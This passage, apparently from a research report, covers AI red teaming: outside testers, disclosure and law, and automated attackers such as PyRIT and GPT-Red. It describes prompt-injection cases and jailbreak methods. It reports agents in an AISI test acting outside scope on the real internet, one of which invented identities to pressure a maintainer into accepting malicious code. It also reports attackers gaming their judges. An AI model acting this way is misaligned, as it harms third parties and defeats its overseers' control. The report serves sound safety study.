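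An independent party could also plant 40 weaknesses in the product beforehand, so that the organisers know how many of them each group missed. Planted weaknesses may not resemble natural ones, so the groups should get credit for finding either kind. Few studies come close to this design. Companies have little reason to pay for an experiment that might embarrass their staff, and outsiders can't run it without the company's cooperation.

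Another method, which biologists use to count animals, takes less work and needs only two groups who search separately. Suppose insiders find 20 weaknesses, outsiders find 15, and five are on both lists. The outsiders found a quarter of the insiders' weaknesses, so they probably found about a quarter of all of them, which makes the total about 60 (20 × 15 ÷ 5). The two groups together found 30, so about 30 remain undiscovered. If 12 weaknesses had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 25, and about two would remain.

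The real number is usually higher than this estimate, because both groups tend to find the easy weaknesses, so their lists overlap more than the calculation assumes. Even so, a company that already pays for both kinds of test could do the calculation in an afternoon, provided it let the outsiders finish before fixing what its own team had found.

### Microsoft's alliance

In late July 2026 Microsoft launched the External Red Team Alliance, or EXTRA. Through it, the company's AI Red Team funded 18 university labs on six continents and is building a network of specialists who can join its tests when the team does not know a language, a subject or a kind of attack well enough.

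Microsoft says it seeks outside expertise because any single team's knowledge is limited, and adds that most AI safety testing still takes place inside individual organisations. It cites computer security, where independent researchers routinely find risks that a product's maker would not have found alone. It says of outside expertise that "in many cases, it is essential". Microsoft would probably not have acknowledged these limits in its own red team if the team could cover everything, although such a programme also brings the company some good publicity.

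The gifts are unrestricted, so Microsoft doesn't tell the labs what to study or expect anything for its products in return. Some labs are studying how people can attack AI systems, and others are studying how AI can help defenders. The lack of conditions protects the researchers' independence, but it also means a lab can take the money and never test a Microsoft product. The network of specialists is more likely than the labs to find flaws in Microsoft's products.

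NYU (2026) reports that its Alignment Research Group received $25,000 from Microsoft. If all 18 labs got the same amount, Microsoft spent $450,000. At an American university, $25,000 covers only part of the cost of a doctoral student for a year, so the gifts are too small to build a rival to Microsoft's own team. They may still influence researchers, since a lab that hopes for another gift has a reason to soften its criticism of Microsoft.

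### Tests that reached real people

Outside testers can also cause harm. On July 28, 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. AI agents that were supposed to attack a simulated network had been acting on the real internet. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs of the exercise with seven models. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the agreed scope. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

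In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped the tests within an hour of discovering the problem, but the activity had gone on since July 25. AISI has found no evidence of lasting harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but had not told them how they could use it. It had also switched off the developers' cyber filters to see what the models could do at their most capable. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to think that it couldn't solve the exercise without going out of bounds. Nobody was watching the runs live. AISI had some warning, since a week earlier it had reported that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations.

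OpenAI (2026) described a second case at Irregular, a security company that tests its models. Irregular had told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model broke into the real site.

Such accidents can also happen in internal testing. The incident involving Hugging Face, which contributed to the pause in Astra's development, began in OpenAI's own tests. But each outside team that receives a model without its filters adds to the risk. AISI is adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, and OpenAI is reviewing how it handles testers' requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. If developers respond by giving outsiders less access, the tests will be safer but will find fewer weaknesses.

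### Permission, access and somewhere to report

AISI tests OpenAI's models under a voluntary agreement, so it depends on the company for access. Even a willing company can accidentally make a test less useful. After AISI broke GPT-5.5's safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking how well the final safeguards worked.

Outside researchers who have no agreement with an AI company get less access and take more risk. Companies' terms of service often forbid attempts to get around safeguards, so a researcher who finds a jailbreak may lose the account they need for their work. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues asked companies to promise not to sue or ban people who test in good faith and follow rules for disclosing what they find. In 2022 the US Department of Justice told prosecutors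 not to bring computer-hacking charges over good-faith security research. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing, and it is unclear whether it protects someone who tests a chatbot for racial bias, because bias isn't a security flaw in the usual sense.

A tester also needs somewhere to send the finding. Zenity could use an established programme because AgentForger was a software flaw with an obvious owner. It is harder to know where to report that a chatbot gives dangerous advice to people with eating disorders, or that one jailbreak works on five companies' models. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes standard forms for reporting AI flaws, disclosure programmes that accept more than security bugs, and a centre that would pass each report to every affected company. AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have studied how far the methods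 for disclosing software flaws would work for AI safeguards.

A shared centre would be especially useful for jailbreaks, because otherwise the first company to receive a report may fix its own model and leave its competitors exposed. The centre would also hold working attacks that criminals would like to steal, so it would need good security.

### Laws on outside testing

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them with attacks, but lets developers do this themselves. Developers who sign the EU's July 2025 code of practice for such models also agree to have qualified independent evaluators assess a model's most serious risks. They can skip this if the model is about as safe as one that has already passed an assessment, or if they search for suitable evaluators and find none.

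The code also covers testing after release. Signatories agree to give some independent evaluators free access to their models, and not to retaliate against them for testing a model or publishing the results, as long as the evaluators follow certain rules, such as leaving users' data alone. This is close to the safe harbour that Longpre and colleagues wanted, though it doesn't cover everybody who finds a flaw. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined in 2025. A developer that doesn't sign has to show another way that it complies with the Act.

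Illinois's SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, is the first US state law to require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits start in 2028. California's SB 53 requires large developers to disclose to what extent outside evaluators took part in assessing catastrophic risks, but a developer can comply by reporting that none did.

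An audit may involve no red teaming. An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety plan without trying a single jailbreak, and the plan may leave out the attack that matters. DORA, by contrast, requires European banks to have outside testers attack their live systems.

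## Can automated attackers fill the gaps?

Automated red teaming uses software, usually other AI models, to write attacks and judge whether they worked. Software can send an email assistant a hundred thousand hostile messages in a weekend, in 20 languages, without getting tired or upset. Most red teamers in the Chinese interviews didn't rely on the tools they had, but attack software has improved a great deal since then.

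### The attack loop

Most of these tools repeat the same steps:

1. A person sets a goal, such as getting the email assistant to send a private file to a stranger.
2. An AI model, the attacker, writes a message meant to achieve the goal.
3. The assistant reads the message and responds.
4. A judge decides whether the attack worked. It may be a simple program that checks whether the file left the mailbox, or another AI model that reads the response.
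5. The attacker receives the response and the verdict, and revises the message.

The loop ends when an attack works or the attacker runs out of attempts.

Microsoft's red team runs this loop with a free toolkit it built, described in *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024). The toolkit records every exchange and can alter a message before sending it, for example by translating it, encoding it or putting it in an image. In one demonstration, OpenAI's GPT-4o played the attacker against Gandalf, an online game in which a chatbot guards a password and becomes harder to fool at each of ten levels. GPT-4o got the password at the first four levels.

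People had supplied much of the strategy, though. They instructed GPT-4o to pose as a distressed ally of the wizard Gandalf and ask for the answer in an unusual spelling, and it did that at the first level. So the demonstration is better evidence that the loop works than that GPT-4o could invent an attack.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the team used to probe entirely by hand and now uses PyRIT to automate part of the work. Because a model's answers vary, the team can also use PyRIT to repeat an attack many times and estimate how often it succeeds.

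### Attackers that learn

GPT-4o did not get better at attacking Gandalf after the demonstration. But an attacker trained by *reinforcement learning*, which rewards a model for its successes, does improve. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes one that the company trained to attack the agent in its Atlas browser.

This attacker could test an attack in a simulator before committing to it. The simulator returned everything the browser agent would do, including its private reasoning. OpenAI hides that reasoning from users, so a criminal would have less information to work with. In one case the attacker planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive.

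OpenAI reports that the automated attacker found strategies that had appeared neither in its human red-teaming campaign nor in outside reports. This is the most direct evidence that automation can find attacks an internal team misses. However, OpenAI doesn't say how many strategies were new or how long the human red-teamers had searched, so they might have found some of the new strategies with more time.

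In a larger effort at the same company, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (*GPT-Red*, 2026) trained an attacker and several defending models at the same time. The attacker earned a reward when it made a defender fail, and the defenders earned one for resisting the attack and finishing their original task. Early in training, the attacker simply told models to ignore their instructions. As the defenders improved, it moved on to more elaborate deceptions, such as planting text that a defender mistook for its own earlier reasoning.

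GPT-Red also attacked a real product, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then posed as a trusted administrator and got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents. It also achieved its two other goals, including cancelling another customer's order.

Outside testers have such software too. In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published its own automated method for finding jailbreaks.

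### People against machines

Several studies have compared human and automated attackers. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users to solve 30 puzzles on Crucible, a practice site run by the security company Dreadnode (*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, 2025). Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences with software and held a human competition (*The Attacker Moves Second*, 2025). Lin, Jones and colleagues set people and AI agents to find weaknesses in a university network of about 8,000 machines (*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, 2026). OpenAI's own summary of its GPT-Red work compares the company's attacker with entrants in a public competition (*GPT-Red*, 2026).

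| Test | People | Machines |
|---|---|---|
| Crucible puzzles, 2024–25 | Solved 47.6% by hand | Solved 69.5% with automation |
| A selection of published defences, 2025 | More than 500 entrants, taken together, succeeded in 100% of scenarios | A search program succeeded in 69% |
| A university network, 2026 | Ten security professionals took part | An agent called ARTEMIS did better than nine of the ten |
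| Hidden instructions aimed at GPT-5.1, 2026 | Succeeded in 13% of scenarios | GPT-Red succeeded in 84% |

The Crucible result is weaker than its size suggests. Mulla and colleagues had to infer from the logs who had used automation. They began by labelling sessions with more than 1,000 messages as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, so anyone who gave up after five tries lowered the manual success rate. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones. People who can write an attack program are probably also more skilled than those who can't. The gap in success rates may therefore be due as much to persistence and skill as to automation.

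Mulla and colleagues recommend combining human creativity with automation, but their figures don't clearly support this. Users who mixed the two on a puzzle solved it 63.1% of the time, while those who used only automation solved it 76.9% of the time. The mixed group may have faced harder puzzles, or turned to automation only after failing by hand.

Nasr and colleagues compared one program with the combined successes of more than 500 people, so a typical entrant may well have done worse than the program. The comparison still matters to a company, because many attackers target its products at once. The ARTEMIS study is about attacking ordinary computer networks, not AI products, but a red team needs those skills too.

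GPT-Red's lead is the largest and the most recent. The human attacks came from a competition that Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*. The competition's 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios, or about 510 per pairing of model and scenario. They could choose which models to attack, without knowing their names, and a few skilled people disproportionately influenced the results. The 13% may therefore understate what the best entrants could have achieved by concentrating on GPT-5.1, though uneven effort probably doesn't explain a gap of 71 percentage points. Even with a single attack per scenario, GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the human entrants.

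People and machines both received the scenario, the goal and the place where the attack had to go. The test measured how well they could search for the right words, and the best machines are now well ahead at this. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, because people may think of scenarios or classes of attack that it misses.

### Many attacks, few ideas

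An attacker that succeeds a thousand times may have found only one weakness. Tava (2026), in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, studied why trained attackers tend to repeat themselves. After 12 rounds of training against a fixed defender, an attacker scored 0.496 on a measure of how much variety it had kept. An attacker whose defender trained alongside it scored 0.891, but its attacks became less varied later.

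Tava traces the narrowing to rewarding the attacker only for success. Attacks that resembled earlier successes worked 10 to 15 percentage points more often than those that resembled earlier failures, so the attacker learned to write more of them. That would suit a scammer, who needs only one trick that works, but a red team learns very little from hundreds of versions of the same trick.

One remedy is to reward variety as well as success. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) lists several ways to do this, such as rewarding attacks that differ from the attacker's past attempts. In tests described in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), rewarding variety slightly reduced success on familiar tasks but increased it on unfamiliar ones. But with some other training settings, the same change made training collapse.

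*PIPETTE* (2026) found that attackers could also earn a reward for variety by rewording a few strategies. For example, an email from "the finance department" and one from "the accounts team" use different words for the same lie. *PIPETTE* instead keeps a list of the strategies an attacker has used and rewards those the list doesn't cover. The list has to grow during training, because otherwise the attacker could find one new strategy and keep repeating it. It also has to keep the old entries, or the attacker could go back to strategies it had dropped.

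Wallace and colleagues got more varied attacks by training an attacker against nine defenders with different strengths. An attacker trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow class of attacks, but the one trained against nine learned to look for each defender's weakness. Attacks that beat one model often failed against the others.

Human attackers also repeat themselves. In Dziemian and colleagues' competition, some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, and entrants could reuse attacks from one model on another. A red team therefore shouldn't assume that attacks written by people are varied. It can sort a sample of successful attacks, both human and automated, by the weakness each one exploits, and report the number of weaknesses alongside the number of successes.

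### Attackers that play a part

Another way to vary attacks is to tell the attacker whom to imitate. In *PersonaTeaming*, Deng, Jha and colleagues (2026) added personas to an existing program that rewrites harmful requests. They tested the modified program on six models, using GPT-4o both to write the attacks and to judge the answers. The variety score is higher when the attacks share fewer words.

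| Persona given to the attacker | Attacks that succeeded | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| A historical revisionist | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| A yoga instructor | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Experts in attacking, invented by a model | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Ordinary users, invented by a model | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The historical revisionist persona did best because it set harmful requests in the past, which often bypassed the models' safety training. But an attacker that always plays the same persona tends to reuse the same material. Inventing a new expert to suit each request made the attacks both more successful and more varied.

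These personas do not solve the problem of understanding attackers. A model playing a yoga instructor has to imagine her perspective, much as participants in the psychology experiments imagined their partners', and nobody has asked a real instructor. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the personas can be stereotypical and fall far short of real people's experience. The variety score also counts words, so it can't distinguish a new idea from an old one phrased differently.

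Personas may be more useful as prompts for people. Deng and colleagues asked 11 professionals who test AI systems to write their own personas, and the resulting attacks surprised all of them. One described a product designer, and the software produced a request for a speech against the needs of disabled people. This attack worked on the model. Participants also held back less when they wrote about an invented character than when they wrote as themselves. The study didn't measure whether this helped them find more weaknesses.

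### Somebody still chooses the goal

More attempts help only if the judge would flag a success. If nobody has instructed the judge to check for a particular harm, the attacker won't find it, however many attempts it makes.

For example, the hackers who hid a request about nuclear weapons in their malware presumably wanted the model to refuse. An automated attacker rewarded for getting forbidden answers would have learned to avoid refusals.

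GPT-Red works within similar limits. For each scenario, OpenAI specifies what the attacker can control and what counts as success, and the attacker can normally change only one tool's response or a few unimportant files. These limits keep the attacks realistic, but they also exclude some real ones. For example, a scenario that lets the attacker change only one web page would exclude the attack on ChatGPT Agent that combined two software flaws with a hijacked agent.

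*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) makes a broader version of this argument. It accepts that automated attackers beat people on benchmarks, but argues that anyone who concludes from this that automation is replacing human red teams takes the benchmark's framing for granted. It focuses on the gap between the people a threat model describes and the people who will use the system, and compares this to a problem in medicine. Pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, can give misleading readings on darker skin, and repeating the test a million times on people with light skin would not have revealed this.

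Models can also suggest goals for an attack. A current model can write a long list of ways to misuse an email assistant, including some that the red team may not have thought of. This is worth doing because it takes almost no effort. But the strategies that OpenAI's Atlas attacker discovered were new ways to reach goals that people had set, and none of these studies tested whether a model would think of harms that a good team had missed. A company could test this by asking a model for its own list when the red team writes the dated list of attacks it should keep anyway. A year later, the company would check which list had included more of the attacks that occurred.

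### Models as specialists

Models can now supply much of the knowledge that small teams lack. One OpenAI model outscored every human specialist on SecureBio's test of practical molecular biology. A single model can also attack an email assistant in all 60 combinations of language and subject, which no company could hire enough people to cover. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes a Dreadnode agent that ran 674 attacks on Meta's Llama Scout model. Some of the agent's most serious findings came from translating the request into another language, and it combined translation with gradually escalating conversations.

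However, a model may refuse to use its knowledge of dangerous subjects in a test. According to Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*, heavily safety-trained models decline to plan attacks involving sensitive subjects such as self-harm and weapons of mass destruction. Dreadnode therefore used a Chinese model, Kimi 2.5, both to attack Llama Scout and to judge its answers. This gets around the refusals, but if Kimi can't recognize why an answer is dangerous, it will neither try to elicit that answer nor report it. As of May 2026, nobody had formally compared the agent with expert humans.

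Developers' own red teams have an advantage here because they can use models that never learned to refuse. Wallace and colleagues used such a model as the attacker in several experiments. OpenAI also keeps GPT-Red internal to prevent criminals from using it, so a business that builds an email assistant on OpenAI's models can't use it either.

Judging is harder to automate than attacking, and training an attacker against an unreliable judge makes the judge's verdicts even less reliable. Suppose a real attack works 1% of the time, while a harmless trick fools the judge 20% of the time. An attacker that learns from the judge's verdicts will learn the trick, and its reported success rate will rise even though it finds no real attacks. This happened during OpenAI's training. In one exercise, the defender was told not to use symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked it to answer in Chinese, and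 the program that checked the answers counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers commonly exploited such ambiguities.

Nasr and colleagues dealt with this by checking all their attacks by hand. That is practical for a few hundred successes but not for a hundred thousand. Companies can reduce the work by choosing goals that a simple program can check. Dziemian and colleagues did this for most scenarios, where a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action. They still needed a model to judge whether the agent's reply would have alerted the user, and they didn't tune its pass mark on the competition's data. No simple program can tell whether medical advice is dangerous, so a doctor still has to check at least a sample.

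### Flaws that scanners missed

Security staff have become more sceptical of full automation, according to a survey by Cobalt that Salivio (2026) reported in *Cobalt study says automated AI tests miss key flaws*. Cobalt sells human-led security testing, so it benefits if companies distrust full automation. The survey covered 455 security professionals at organisations with more than 500 employees. In 78% of security teams, automated scanners had missed at least one critical flaw. Support for fully automated penetration testing fell from 29% to 9% in a year, and 47% preferred to combine automation with human testers.

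The survey's 78% figure doesn't show that human testers do better than scanners. A team that has used either for years has probably seen misses. A useful comparison would test both on the same products and count what each missed. Many scanners also look mainly for known patterns, so the survey is weak evidence about automated attackers like GPT-Red that revise their attempts.

The respondents seem to distinguish between uses. The share who favoured automated testing for low-risk systems rose by 22 percentage points to 47%, while support for using it everywhere fell sharply. Cobalt's security chief, Andrew Obadiaru, argues that many flaws in AI products depend on how the whole application works, so a tool will miss them unless it can take the design into account. This is plausible, and it fits the two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent that looked harmless until testers considered the whole product.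 But this limit depends on what information the tool has, and a company could give an AI agent the design documents.

### Dividing the work

The evidence supports using software for most of the search for attacks. Once someone has specified a goal, a place to attack and a reliable check for success, a trained automated attacker will probably find more working attacks than people would, and it can repeat the search for every new version of a product. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* likewise finds automation useful when an exercise has clear limits. It adds that what counts as a failure or a harm is often subjective. At one public red-teaming event, judges worked all weekend to assess each report by hand.

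People should spend the time this saves on choosing goals, studying real attackers and users, and exploring the product without a fixed target. When a person finds a new kind of attack, software can produce a thousand variations to show how far the weakness extends. Specialists should check a sample of the judge's decisions, including answers it passed as safe, because checking only the answers it flagged would not reveal the harmful ones it missed.

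A company also needs an attacker that didn't help train the product. OpenAI used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, and the strongest version of that model then failed against only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. Yet when Gray Swan tried attacks from its competitions on the same model, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 27%. The two rates aren't directly comparable, because they measure different attacks and different numbers of attempts, but a reader who saw only the 0.05% would have expected the competition attacks to fail almost every time.

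Even a very large automated search can leave serious weaknesses for others to find, as OpenAI's search for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 did. OpenAI plans to keep running automated attacks while customers use the model. This makes sense because real attackers will keep searching too.
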